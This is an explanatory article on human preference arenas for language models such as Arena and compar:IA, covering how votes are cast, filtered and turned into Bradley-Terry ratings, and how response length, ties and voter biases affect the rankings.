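# Human preference arenas for language models and the effect of response length

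## What a preference arena is and how a vote is cast

A preference arena is a website where people compare answers from two language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and vote for the answer they prefer. The site hides the models' names until the user has voted, and its operators turn the votes into a ranking. The largest arena, Arena (arena.ai), started in 2023 as a university project called Chatbot Arena. Its text ranking is now based on more than nine million votes.

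### One battle

Arena calls a single comparison a battle. The user types any request into an empty text box, such as a request for a poem or for help with a bug in some code. The site picks two models, sends both the same prompt and shows their answers side by side as A and B. The founders, who described their method in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), left the box empty because they wanted prompts as varied as real use.

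If neither answer stands out, the user can write a follow-up and read two more replies before voting. The average battle in the 2024 data had 1.3 turns, so at least 70% ended after a single prompt. The user then has four options: A is better, B is better, "tie", or "both are bad". A vote for A or B is called a decisive vote. The other two options are for users who cannot choose, with "both are bad" reserved for cases where neither answer is any good.

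The site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the user votes. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026), follow-up prompts go to the same pair until the user votes, and then the site draws new models for the next response. One long chat can therefore contain several battles between different models.

Arena hides the models' names so that a company's reputation doesn't influence the vote. It also lets people choose two models by name and compare them, but according to its *FAQ*, those votes don't count toward the ranking.

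Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) announced that, from May 2026, the ranking would also count votes from sessions in which a user was chatting with one model. Arena had already been turning 10% of these sessions into battles between two randomly chosen models. These voters are in the middle of a task, whereas others go to the site to compare models. They can skip the choice, but Arena discards skips, so every counted vote from this source names A or B. Their requests come with earlier conversation attached and lean towards longer queries, harder prompts and coding.

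Chiang and colleagues asked voters to compare answers instead of marking them out of ten because they reasoned that they could hardly hold thousands of strangers to one marking scheme, whereas anyone can say which of two answers they like better. But a vote doesn't record the voter's reason, so a vote for A because it was correct counts the same as a vote for A because it was nicely laid out.

### Why fixed tests fell short

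Before arenas, researchers mostly compared models on fixed sets of questions with an answer key, such as the multiple-choice test MMLU. These tests are cheap to run, and anyone can repeat them. But the questions are on the public web, and developers train models on text from there, so a model may have seen the answers during training, which researchers call contamination. Fixed tests also cover few of the open-ended requests people make of a chatbot. There is no answer key for a cover letter or a travel itinerary, and a multiple-choice question doesn't let the user ask for changes to a response.

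An arena avoids both problems because its users keep supplying new prompts. LMArena (the platform's name at the time) estimated that around 70% of each month's prompts were new and concluded that no model could prepare for them. That conclusion is fair for the wording of particular prompts but less convincing for the kind of prompt, since a developer who has seen many battles can learn what people tend to ask and what sort of answer they tend to like.

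The prompts were varied. When Chiang and colleagues sorted them by topic, they found 600 clusters, the largest with about 1% of the total. To test whether topic affected which model won, they took 30 prompts from each of several clusters and collected answers from OpenAI's GPT-4 and from Llama-2-70b-chat, an open model made by Meta. A newer version of GPT-4 chose the better answer in each pair, acting as an LLM judge, which is a language model that does this job in place of a person. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python and 53.3% on film recommendations.

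The same two models can seem far apart or nearly equal in quality depending on which users are asking the questions, and an arena's operators do not choose its users. Chiang and colleagues expected their users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers who like to try the latest models. English made up 77% of the conversations.

### The first check against experts

By January 2024 the platform had gathered about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people, none of whom had shown any qualification for judging. To check the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues randomly selected 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo, then among the strongest models, and Llama-2-13B, and another 160 between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. They gave the prompts and answers to experts, who were graduate students at Berkeley. The experts did not know which model had written which answer and were told to check facts carefully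 with a search engine. Each battle took them three to five minutes. GPT-4 judged the same battles.

| | Against Llama-2-13B | Against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd agrees with expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Crowd agrees with expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| The two experts agree | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| Crowd agrees with GPT-4 as judge | 75.6% | 75.6% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, crowd | 81.2% | 76.3% |
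| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, expert 1 | 89.4% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, expert 2 | 86.9% | 89.4% |

Chiang and colleagues took the agreement rates of 72% to 83% as a sign that the votes were of decent quality. The experts disagreed with each other mostly because a prompt had no right answer. They attribute the crowd's falling short of the experts mostly to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

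The agreement rates overstate how closely the crowd matched the experts, though, because both match-ups were lopsided. In the battles against Llama-2-13B, the voters preferred GPT-4-Turbo 81.2% of the time, and expert 1 preferred it 89.4% of the time. If their choices were otherwise unrelated, both would pick GPT-4-Turbo in 0.812 × 0.894, or about 73%, of battles, and both would pick Llama in another 2%. They would therefore agree 75% of the time by chance, and the paper found 72.8% agreement. The same calculation for the other three pairings of crowd and expert gives 67% to 73%, where the paper found 74% to 83%. The calculation is rough because it treats every vote as a win or a loss and ignores ties, and a sample of this size leaves several points of chance error in either direction. Still, most of the headline agreement would have appeared even if the voters' and experts' choices in each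 battle had been unrelated.

The win rates are stronger evidence. The crowd, both experts and the LLM judge all put GPT-4-Turbo well ahead of both rivals. The crowd's margin was six to thirteen percentage points narrower than the experts', as one would expect if some voters miss errors that a fact-checker catches. The 2023 votes were good enough to distinguish a strong model from a weak one. But the check did not include two models of nearly equal strength, which is the comparison people now want from the ranking.

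### From Chatbot Arena to Arena

The founders, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, with others at Stanford and San Diego, began collecting votes in April 2023. Chiang and colleagues reported over 1.5 million votes in slides for a machine-learning conference in 2024. By the following year the platform had been renamed LMArena, and it reported more than 3 million votes (LMArena, 2025). By early 2026 it was called Arena. Besides text, it has separate rankings for images, video, web search and building websites. In June 2026 it added a ranking of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. This ranking uses votes and signs of how a session went, such as whether the user had to retry. The project is now a company that sells evaluations to the developers whose models it ranks. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) put the annualised revenue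 from this business at $100 million.

On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked 427 models for text, based on 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (High) came first with a rating of 1,527, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon (High) came second with 1,520. The word in brackets is the level of reasoning effort at which the model ran. Meta's best model came fourth and Anthropic's best came fifth. Claude Opus 4.7 (High) came tenth with 1,501.

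A rating is a model's estimated strength, which Arena calculates from the votes using a statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model. A gap of 400 points means the higher-rated model has ten-to-one odds of winning. Carbon, in first place, leads Argon, in second, by 7 points, so it should win about 51% of decisive votes between them. The 26-point gap between first and tenth place corresponds to a win rate of about 54%. In the 2024 expert check, the crowd's win rates for GPT-4-Turbo correspond to gaps of about 200 and 250 points, the smaller of which is roughly eight times the current gap between first and tenth place.

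The lead is also uncertain. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of the rankings on a Chinese technology news site, gave Carbon's rating a margin of 10 points either way because the model had only 4,262 votes. Argon had 27,193 votes and a margin of 5, so the two ranges overlap. No model holds first place for long, either. In early September, IT之家 ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first, with a rating of 1,507. By 22 November it had lost only three points but had dropped to sixth, behind five models that had entered the ranking since.

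### Other arenas

The French government runs an arena called compar:IA, which opened to the public in October 2024. It came from a joint project of the Ministry of Culture and the state's digital directorate, and its first version used code from Chatbot Arena. Battles work much as they do on Arena, but users can also react to individual messages. After voting, they see an estimate of the electricity used to produce each answer, as well as the models' names.

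The main purpose of compar:IA is to gather records of human preferences in French, which hardly exist elsewhere. Developers use such records to train models as well as to rank them, and most of the public ones are in English. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, cite one large open collection of chatbot conversations that is 1.5% French. By February 2026 compar:IA had collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes, with about 89% of the material in French. The French state publishes the data under an open licence after removing every conversation that appears to contain personal details, about 5% of the total. Under the licence, answers from proprietary models and some open ones may be used only for analysis and evaluation, not for training.

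Schools and universities widely use the site as a teaching tool. It needs no account and avoids technical vocabulary. Pix, a national platform for certifying digital skills, has included it in a course on AI that Termignon and colleagues expected to reach more than 1.5 million students in 2026. Its voters therefore differ from Arena's enthusiasts, but they are hardly representative of France, since science, technology and education account for nearly a third of the prompts. A ranking was added in November 2025. Its makers describe it as exploratory and educational, and ask readers to treat the positions as indicative.

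SEAL Showdown and Human Arena are two more arenas useful for comparison. Scale AI, which supplies training data to model developers, runs SEAL Showdown and draws the voters from its own network of contributors. Human Arena is a research arena and part of a project named RSI Arena.

### What the voter has to go on

Someone looking at two answers notices their length first, then their layout. Researchers measure length in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, each roughly three quarters of an English word. The average response in the 2024 data had 269 tokens, or about 200 words. Models write in markdown, a set of typed marks that the site converts into formatting. A hash sign at the start of a line makes a heading, a pair of asterisks on each side of a word makes it bold, and a hyphen starts a bullet point. The same content can therefore appear as a plain paragraph or as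 a page of headings and lists.

Voters notice length and layout within a second, but checking whether an answer is true can take minutes, as it did for the Berkeley graduate students, and the site doesn't require voters to take that time. Arena now adjusts its ratings for length and formatting, a procedure it calls style control, in effect acknowledging that these features influence votes on their own.

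Why people vote for one answer over another is a separate question from what we can infer from a ranking based on their votes. Even if every voter judged on substance alone, the ranking would still reflect the requests and tastes of the people who took part. If someone votes for an answer because it is longer, the vote is still a true record of that person's preference. That record is useful to someone building a chatbot, but much less useful to someone choosing a model to check a contract.

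## Which models are paired and which votes count

For every battle, Arena chooses which two models will answer and later decides whether to count the vote. Voters see neither decision. Both affect the ranking, because some models meet far more often than others and Arena discards about a tenth of votes as duplicates alone.

### How Arena chooses the pair

Drawing every pair of models with equal probability would be the simplest rule, but it would use many votes on predictable results. With 100 models there are 4,950 possible pairs, and in many of them one model is plainly stronger.

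One more vote helps more when a pair of models has fewer votes. Suppose each model wins half of their battles. After 25 votes, the typical chance error in the measured win rate is 10 percentage points, and one more vote lowers it by about 0.19 points. After 400 votes, the error is 2.5 points, and one more vote lowers it by about 0.003 points, roughly a sixtieth as much. An extra vote also helps more when the models are evenly matched, because their results are harder to predict. If one model wins 90% of the time, the error after 25 votes is only 6 points.

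Chiang and colleagues proposed a rule for adaptive pairing. If a pair has *n* votes and its results have variance *v*, the chance of drawing it is proportional to √(*v*/*n*) − √(*v*/(*n*+1)), which is the amount by which the next vote should narrow the uncertainty. To test the rule, they fitted ratings to 213,576 real votes, treated those ratings as the truth and simulated new battles. Adaptive pairing needed 4,400 votes to estimate the win rates between pairs to a set precision, and random pairing needed 6,800. To estimate the ratings, adaptive pairing needed 16,400 votes and random pairing needed 17,200.

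The saving is large for win rates but only about 5% for ratings, which the public ranking uses. Ratings probably benefit less because each one is based on a model's battles with every opponent, so it depends less on any single pairing.

Arena's current rules are simpler. According to its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), last updated in April, public models typically have an equal chance of selection, but Arena can raise the chance for new or leading ones, partly for accuracy and partly to give users a good experience. Every battle must include at least one publicly available model, and at least 20% of battles must include two. Up to 80% can therefore include an unreleased model that a developer is testing.

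A model needs at least 1,000 votes before Arena lists it, and usually gets more. That minimum is low for the comparisons people now make. Margins of error shrink roughly with the square root of the number of votes. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had a margin of 10 points with 4,262 votes, so 1,000 votes would give a margin of about 20 points, compared with a gap of 26 points between first and tenth place.

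Arena also retires models from battles, for example when a newer version replaces them or several developers offer something cheaper and better. Votes from their past battles stay in the calculation because they are still evidence about the opponents.

### Correcting for unequal draws

The Bradley-Terry method accounts for the strength of each opponent, so a model doesn't lose rating points just because it faces strong rivals. But it summarises each model's strength in one number, and real models don't fit that perfectly. For example, a model might do better against one rival than their ratings imply, and its rating would then depend on how often Arena paired the two.

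Because some pairs are drawn more often than others, Chiang and colleagues divide each vote's weight by the probability of drawing its pair. If one pair is ten times as likely to be drawn as another, each of its votes gets a tenth of the weight, and the two pairs have equal influence overall. The ratings then estimate what would have happened if every pair had been drawn equally often.

This makes the estimates less precise, which offsets some of what Arena gains by concentrating votes on new models. For example, a model might have 100 votes against one opponent and 10 against another. If both opponents count equally, the average of the two win rates is about as precise as it would be with 36 votes split evenly between them, because the 10 votes determine half of the average. When Arena introduced an improved weighting scheme in July 2025, it reported wider margins of error and warned of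 more ties in the ranking.

Arena states that reweighting keeps the ratings unbiased whatever probabilities Arena sets. That is a fair claim about how often pairs meet, provided that every pair has some chance of meeting. But a model released this month can't battle one that Arena retired last year, and reweighting can't make up for the missing votes. It also doesn't correct for changes in the users or their requests from one year to the next.

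### Which votes Arena throws out

Hiding the models' names achieves little if the user can ask for them. Chiang and colleagues originally removed conversations that contained the name of a model or developer, such as "Claude" or "OpenAI". That rule would also remove a question about Claude Monet. In July 2025 Arena described a more selective filter. A language model labels conversations in which the user tries to make the models identify themselves, and Arena discards these, which account for fewer than 4% of votes. The filter doesn't catch users who recognise a model by its writing style without asking.

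Duplicate prompts account for more of the removed votes. If thousands of people type the same greeting, the ranking starts to measure which model is best at answering greetings. Arena therefore keeps only a limited number of battles for each of the most frequent 0.5% of prompts, which removes around 10% of all votes. The method only matches identical text, so if two people ask the same riddle in different words, both votes count.

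Votes cast at random are harder to find, because no single vote looks wrong. In September 2025 Arena began removing votes from users with "statistically anomalous voting patterns". Its announcement doesn't describe the test, but Chiang and colleagues had published one in 2024. They scored each vote based on how earlier users had voted on the same pair. If the second model had won only 10% of those battles, a vote for it scored about 0.1, and a vote for the first model scored 1. A model that usually loses will sometimes win, so one low score means little. The test combines a user's scores and flags the user if the result is too low to be plausibly due to chance. At the stricter of two settings, five scores of 0.1 in a row would be enough to flag a user. The checks come at five random points in the user's first 100 votes, so that a manipulator can't predict when to vote normally.

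Chiang and colleagues tried the test for anomalous users on 25 users hand-picked for repetitive or meaningless prompts, such as "hi" a hundred times, and on 25 ordinary users. At the stricter setting it flagged 14 people, 13 correctly. The paper calls this a true positive rate of about 90%, but that figure is the share of flagged users who were anomalous. The test missed 12 of the 25 anomalous users. These people behaved normally some of the time, as someone trying to promote a favourite model could also do.

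Google's image generator, nicknamed nano-banana, drew a wave of visitors who wanted pictures, and some asked for them in battles between models that could only reply in text. Neither model could produce a picture, so a vote would have compared two failed responses. On 2 September 2025, Arena filtered these requests out of its ranking for models that read images, and on 8 September it filtered them out of the text ranking. In October it removed the rare battles in which a model had faced itself, which occurred while Arena briefly ran the same model through two different connections.

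Arena had applied its filters unevenly across votes, so in January 2026 it rebuilt the process to make them more consistent. It also extended the removal of duplicates to image and video rankings. The rankings hardly changed, which suggests their broad order doesn't depend on the details of the filtering. Arena warned of larger shifts for models with few votes, which include new models competing for the top places.

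Arena sometimes selects votes by date as well. In July 2026 it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for code, images, documents and search using only votes from 1 July onwards, but gave no reason in its changelog.

### Battles in Direct

In March 2026, Arena began inserting battles, called Battles in Direct, into one-model chats. When it started counting votes from these battles on 12 May, it said it would gradually add those collected since March, so some models' ratings could shift without any new battles.

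The scheme brings in many more votes each day, which narrows the margins of error and settles new models' positions sooner. It also changes what the ranking measures, because these votes come from longer and harder requests. A model that is good at long working sessions can therefore rise in the ranking without having improved.

Arena found two biases in these votes. Users favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same developer as the one that had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena corrected for both by adding two terms to the Bradley-Terry calculation for text, image reading, search and documents. In outline, the calculation for a direct battle becomes:

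log odds that the left model wins = difference in strength + left-hand advantage + same-developer advantage

The last term favors whichever model has the same developer as the model that wrote the earlier turns, so it is negative if the favored model is on the right. Arena estimates both advantages and the models' strengths from the votes. If the left-hand advantage were 0.1, two equally good models would split the votes about 52.5% to 47.5%, and Arena would attribute the difference to position. Arena's announcement doesn't give the actual size of either effect.

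The left-hand bias is less worrying than the same-developer bias. Someone in the middle of a task may read the left answer first and click on it if it is good enough, but this evens out over many battles if each model appears on both sides equally often. The same-developer bias would not even out, because users choose which models they chat with, and the developers of the most popular models would get the advantage most often.

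Whether Arena should remove all of that advantage depends on its cause. A model may benefit because it matches the style of the earlier replies, which has little to do with its quality. But people may also have chosen that developer because they like how its models answer, and then the correction removes a real preference. Arena's approach makes sense for a ranking meant to compare models on equal terms, but it can't separate the two causes.

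Discarding skipped votes has a smaller effect. Suppose that 50 people prefer A, 30 prefer B and 20 can't decide. A's win rate is 60% if each undecided vote counts as half a win for each model, and 62.5% if the undecided people skip and Arena discards their votes. Direct battles may therefore make the gaps between models look slightly wider.

### Comparisons inside ordinary chats at Scale AI

SEAL Showdown collects all its votes by interrupting ordinary chats. Users of Scale AI's chat application can talk to any of the available models and switch whenever they like (Scale AI, *SEAL Showdown*, 2025). From time to time, the application invites them to compare two answers, one from the model they were already using and one from a challenger, with both names hidden. The user can prefer the left or the right answer, or mark both as good or both as bad. The chat then continues from the winning answer,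 or from the current model's answer after a tie, and the application suggests switching to the winner.

Users can decline a comparison only before either answer appears, so they may decline because they are busy or uninterested, but not because of the answers. This is better than Arena's arrangement for direct chats, where a skip can depend on the answers. If people skip mainly when two answers are hard to tell apart, the remaining votes overstate how clearly one model is better.

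The drawback is that one side of each pair depends on which model people are already using, which in Scale's case was mostly OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Scale therefore first draws a pool of pairs using Chiang and colleagues' adaptive rule, then waits for a user who is chatting with one of the models in a pair. This spreads battles across models more evenly than usage, though not exactly as the rule intends. Scale's published formula gives every vote equal weight, so pairs compared more often still have more influence on the ratings.

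The current model may also have an advantage because it wrote the earlier replies and the user chose to talk to it. Scale's Bradley-Terry calculation includes a term for this advantage and a constant that can account for a preference for one side of the screen. Arena's direct battles partly avoid the problem by drawing both models at random. The only advantage left is that of a model from the same developer as the earlier one.

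### User-chosen pairs at compar:IA

The French government's arena, compar:IA, lets users choose which models to compare. A user can open the model menu, select "sélection manuelle" and pick any two, according to *Compar :IA pour discuter avec deux modèles d'IA et croiser leurs réponses* (2025), a guide from the Conservatoire national des arts et métiers (Cnam), a French higher-education institution. Even then, the site reveals which model wrote which answer only after the vote. Manual selection is useful for a teacher who wants to show a class how a small model differs from a large one, and compar:IA deliberately offers models of different sizes.

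Letting users choose which two models to compare is a weakness for a ranking. Someone who has chosen the pair has a much better chance of guessing which model wrote each answer than someone shown a random pair from the site's hundred or so models. Users also choose the models they are curious about, so some pairs appear more often than others. Reweighting the votes could correct for that imbalance, but not for the effect of a correct guess.

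Because compar:IA keeps only short-term session identifiers, it has little voting history for spotting unusual voters. Termignon and colleagues acknowledge that some people may not read both answers carefully and may judge by length, tone or formatting. Their ranking also uses reactions to individual messages, which add evidence but come from the same people.

### Checking that voters read the answers

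Small research arenas can check each vote more closely. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), people compared models that AI agents had trained. They voted over four days, online and at COLM, a language model conference in San Francisco. The organisers paired models at random at first, then from the third day favoured pairs with close ratings.

A vote counted only if the voter had time to read both answers. If most of the votes from one browser failed this check, all votes from that browser were dropped. In planted battles where one answer was off-topic, voters chose correctly 100 times out of 102. In a second round, with new versions of the models, they chose correctly 161 times out of 167.

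The checks removed 394 of the 1,685 ordinary votes (23%) in the first round and 125 of 1,444 (9%) in the second. The first-round rate is high for an audience that included people at a research conference. It suggests that hasty voting could be common on public sites too, where filters for leaked names and repeated prompts would not stop it. The near-perfect results on the planted battles are less informative, because voters can quickly see that an answer is about the wrong subject but need knowledge or a search to notice a wrong date in a good answer.

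Strict checks leave a small arena with few usable votes. Huang and colleagues also excluded battles with web search from their ratings, as Arena does for its text ranking, and had 795 usable votes from the first round, fewer than half of those cast.

### Who the voters are

In its FAQ, Arena describes its voters only as a mix of enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users. compar:IA collects no information on its voters' age, education or occupation. Scale knows the most about its voters because it admits only verified users, allows one account each and can consult their résumés. Scale's voters have a median age of 31, and about 32% are in Asia, 25% in North America and 20% in Europe. 65% of prompts are in English.

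Scale AI's users are clearly well educated, but the share with a college degree is probably lower than the 88.6% it reports, because its "college" category includes people who are still studying. Scale has better evidence for calling its users casual. About 60% of them took part in three battles or fewer, and people with fewer than 20 battles each account for 95.3% of the total, so a small core of enthusiasts doesn't dominate the ranking.

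People choose whether to take part on all of these sites, which affects both the prompts and the votes. Termignon and colleagues suspect that visitors to an arena write short, simple prompts to test the models instead of bringing real work. Users of their arena also know that the state may publish what they type, which discourages questions about a legal case or a patient. Comparisons inside ordinary chats draw fewer test prompts because the user already has a task. But the votes still come only from people who chose that application and are willing to stop and vote.

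More votes shrink the margin of error but don't reduce this kind of bias, because the margin measures only chance error. Opinion pollsters deal with it by giving more weight to groups under-represented in their sample. An arena's operators could do the same if they knew who the voters were and had decided whose preferences the ranking should represent. Termignon and colleagues point out that compar:IA lacks this information about its voters. Scale has much of it, but its published formula doesn't weight voters by group.

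## How votes become ratings

The Bradley-Terry method estimates all the models' strengths together, so a 60% win rate against the current leaders counts for more than the same rate against last year's models. Zermelo published the method in 1929, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025).

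### Fitting the ratings

The method gives each model a single rating. If A's rating is *d* points higher than B's, the chance that A beats B is:

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A's win odds are therefore 10^(*d*/400), or ten to one for a 400-point gap.

Arena calculates the ratings with logistic regression, a standard technique for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Each decisive vote becomes a row in a table with one column per model. The row has +1 in the column for the model on the left, −1 in the column for the one on the right and 0 everywhere else. The outcome is 1 if the left model won and 0 if the right one did. The regression gives each model a coefficient, and the left model's coefficient minus the right model's is the predicted log odds that the left model wins.

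The computer looks for the coefficients that make the actual votes most probable. Each vote adds a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of its predicted probability. If a model has a predicted 90% chance of winning, a vote for it adds 0.11 and a vote for its opponent adds 2.30. The best coefficients give the lowest total penalty. When all votes have equal weight, these coefficients make each model's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. If a model had won more often than predicted, raising its rating would lower the penalty, so the coefficients would not yet be the best.

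The table can have extra columns, which is how Arena adjusts for length and formatting.

Arena rescales the coefficients to look like chess ratings. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, by Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, describes this as multiplying by 400 and adding 1,000. But ordinary logistic regression uses natural logarithms, so anyone repeating the calculation with it needs to multiply by 400/ln 10, or about 173.7, instead for a 400-point difference to mean ten-to-one odds.

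The votes determine only the gaps between models' ratings. Adding 50 points to every rating changes none of the predictions, so someone has to fix one point on the scale. Chiang and colleagues set one model's coefficient to zero. Chatbot Arena's public ranking fixed Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from Mistral, at 1,114 points, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025). A rating of 1,500 therefore means nothing by itself, and ratings from two separate calculations are comparable only if they share a reference point.

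The calculation also needs a chain of battles connecting all the models, because otherwise the gap between two separate groups could be any size. A model that had won every battle would get an infinite rating, since a higher rating would always make its record more probable. Angelopoulos and colleagues allow for a penalty on large coefficients, which keeps the rating finite.

### Why Chatbot Arena gave up Elo

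Chatbot Arena originally used the Elo system, which chess organisations have used for over 60 years. In its first ranking, from May 2023, the open model Vicuna-13B came first with 1,169 points. Elo uses the same formula for the chance of winning but updates the ratings after every battle:

new rating = old rating + *K* × (result − predicted chance of winning)

The result is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a draw. *K* controls how far one battle can move a rating. Suppose *K* is 20 and two models start at 1,000. A wins, so A rises to 1,010 and B falls to 990. A now has a predicted 52.9% chance of winning the next battle. If B wins it, A loses 10.6 points, leaving A at 999.4 and B at 1,000.6. Each model has won once, but B is ahead because its win came second.

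Giving recent games more weight makes sense in chess because players improve and decline. A language model with fixed weights doesn't change, so the order of its battles shouldn't affect its rating. Chiang and colleagues found that their Elo ratings varied considerably, and they struggled to find a *K* that kept the ratings stable while letting new models rise quickly. They resorted to shuffling the votes 1,000 times and running Elo on each order. This produced stable ratings, but the confidence intervals from the same runs were too wide.

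In December 2023, with more than 130,000 votes, Chatbot Arena switched from Elo ratings to the Bradley-Terry model. It had the full history of battles, so it didn't need a method like Elo that processes results as they arrive. The ratings and their order hardly changed, but the confidence intervals reflected uncertainty better and were wider for new models with few votes.

Because the new method assumes that models stay the same, Chiang and colleagues also stopped pooling votes for different versions of GPT-4. The March 2023 version scored 1,201 points and the June version 1,152, a gap that predicts a 57% win rate for the older one. But the March version was no longer on the site when newer models arrived, so its rating could have reflected different users or opponents. They returned it to the site, and it continued to do well in 1,000 new votes.

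News reports, including those by IT之家, still call the ratings Elo scores.

### When three results don't fit

Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 battles. A's win odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so the rating gap is 400 × log₁₀(1.5), about 70 points. If B also beats C in 60 of 100 battles, B is about 70 points above C. A is then about 141 points above C, with win odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, and should beat C about 69% of the time. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, call this multiplication of odds the product rule.

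The product rule lets Arena rank a new model among hundreds of others before voters have compared it with all of them. But the rule's predictions can be wrong. The table shows what happens to the ratings if voters also compare A and C 100 times.

| A's wins over C | Fitted gap, A to B and B to C | Predicted win rate, A over B and B over C | Predicted win rate, A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 | 70 points | 60% | 69% |
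| 55 | 35 points | 55% | 60% |
| 40 | 0 points | 50% | 50% |

Suppose A wins 60% of its battles against B, and B wins 60% against C. If A wins 69% against C, the ratings can match all three results. If A wins only 55%, it is still the best model, but no three ratings can reproduce all three results. The fitted ratings then predict a win rate that is off by five percentage points for every pair.

Suppose models A, B and C fight 100 battles per pair, and A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 60 to 40. Results that form a circle like this, as in rock-paper-scissors, are called intransitive. Each model has won 100 of its 200 battles, so all three get the same rating, and the method predicts an even split for pairs that actually split 60 to 40.

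Some mismatch is normal with 100 battles per pair. If the product rule held, a result at least as far from the prediction as 55 would occur by chance about one time in twelve. A circle of 60–40 results would occur less than one time in a thousand.

The compromise can also put two models in the wrong order. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, constructs a case in which model A beats both of its rivals, B and C, but comes second. In round numbers, A beats each of them 60 to 40, and B beats C 88 to 12. B therefore has 128 wins to A's 120, and its rating is about 20 points higher.

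Xing also gives an exact test of whether a set of ratings can reproduce every result. For any loop of models, the log odds of each model beating the next must sum to zero. Real votes fail this test by a small amount, but by more than chance would explain. In an example from Bakshi and colleagues, Meta's Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes against its smaller sibling, Llama 3 8B, whereas their results against other models implied 60.3%.

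### What a gap means in wins

| Rating gap | Higher-rated model's predicted win rate |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 50.3% |
| 13 points | 51.9% |
| 100 points | 64.0% |
| 200 points | 76.0% |
| 400 points | 90.9% |

For closely matched models, seven rating points are worth about one percentage point of win rate.

In IT之家's ranking for early September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led Claude Opus 4.6 (High) by two points, so it should win about 503 of every 1,000 battles between them. Fable 5 led Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (High), which was in eighth place and cost roughly a thirteenth as much per token, by 13 points. Someone comparing the two on 25 prompts should expect to prefer Fable 5 about 13 times and Gemini about 12.

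A model rated 100 points below its opponent still wins more than a third of the time, and every gap within the top ten is much smaller than 100 points.

### How many votes a rating needs

Suppose a new model has 1,000 votes from evenly matched battles against opponents whose ratings are already known. The typical chance error in its win rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 times as far, about 3.1 percentage points either way. At seven rating points per percentage point, that is roughly 22 rating points either way.

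Halving the margin takes four times as many votes, so a margin of 5 points takes about 18,500. In the September ranking, the margin was 11 points for a model with 2,906 votes, 5 points for one with 27,189 and 4 points for one with 72,099. The simple calculation gives 13, 4 and 2.5. It is a reasonable guide, but the published margins shrink more slowly than this as votes increase, probably in part because opponents' ratings are also uncertain.

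Smaller gaps take more battles to confirm. If two models are 13 points apart, it takes about 2,700 direct battles to bring the margin of error on the gap down to 13 points. For a two-point gap, it takes about 116,000 to bring the margin down to two points. Arena doesn't need that many direct battles, because results against other opponents also help, but even Opus 4.6 (High), with 72,099 votes, had a margin twice as wide as its gap to first place.

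### Ties and "both are bad"

Voters don't pick a winner in more than a third of battles. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.8 million battles from May 2023 to August 2024, of which 18.7% ended in "tie" and 17.0% in "both are bad". The basic Bradley-Terry formula allows only wins and losses, so anyone using it has to decide how to handle these other votes.

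How ties are handled can noticeably change the rating gap between two models. Suppose A wins 45 of 100 battles, B wins 25 and 30 are tied. The table shows the gap under four common ways of handling ties, including two extensions of Bradley-Terry.

| Treatment of ties | A's lead over B | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Half a win for each model | 70 points | A tie is evidence that the models are equally strong |
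| Dropped | 102 points | A tie tells us nothing about which model is stronger |
| Rao-Kupper | 78 points | Voters call a tie when the difference is too small to notice |
| Davidson | 102 points | Ties are more common between equals but don't change the odds of winning versus losing |

When Chatbot Arena adopted Bradley-Terry, it counted a tie as half a win for each model. Its later calculation had the same effect, giving a decisive vote a weight of 2 and entering a tie as both a win and a loss, each with a weight of 1. A predicted win rate of 64% is therefore an average score of 0.64 per battle, with ties worth half a point. The stronger model's share of decisive votes should be somewhat higher than 64%.

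Giving each model half a win makes less sense when the vote is "both are bad", because it ignores that one answer may still be much better than the other. Chen and colleagues describe this vote as a judgement against the voter's minimum standard. The number of such votes also depends on how demanding voters are, and Chen and colleagues found that this had changed over time.

Dropping all these votes hardly changed the overall ranking. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.999 between ratings with and without them. This doesn't rule out changes in the top places, because with more than a hundred models spread over hundreds of points, the correlation would stay close to 1 even if several of the leaders swapped places.

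The Rao-Kupper and Davidson methods estimate how often ties occur as well as how strong the models are. Both predict fewer ties as the gap between models grows. For example, if equally strong models tie 30% of the time, Davidson's formula predicts 27% for models 200 points apart and 20% for models 400 points apart.

Ameli and colleagues fitted both methods to 1.37 million comparisons of 129 chatbots. With one tie setting for all pairs, the errors for ties exceeded 10%. Letting the tie rate vary by chatbot made the errors about a hundred times smaller. But the version they feature has 2,580 tie settings (20 per chatbot) for 3,455 pairs, so a close fit is unsurprising. The leading chatbots ranked consistently across the 12 versions they compared, while lower-ranked ones moved more.

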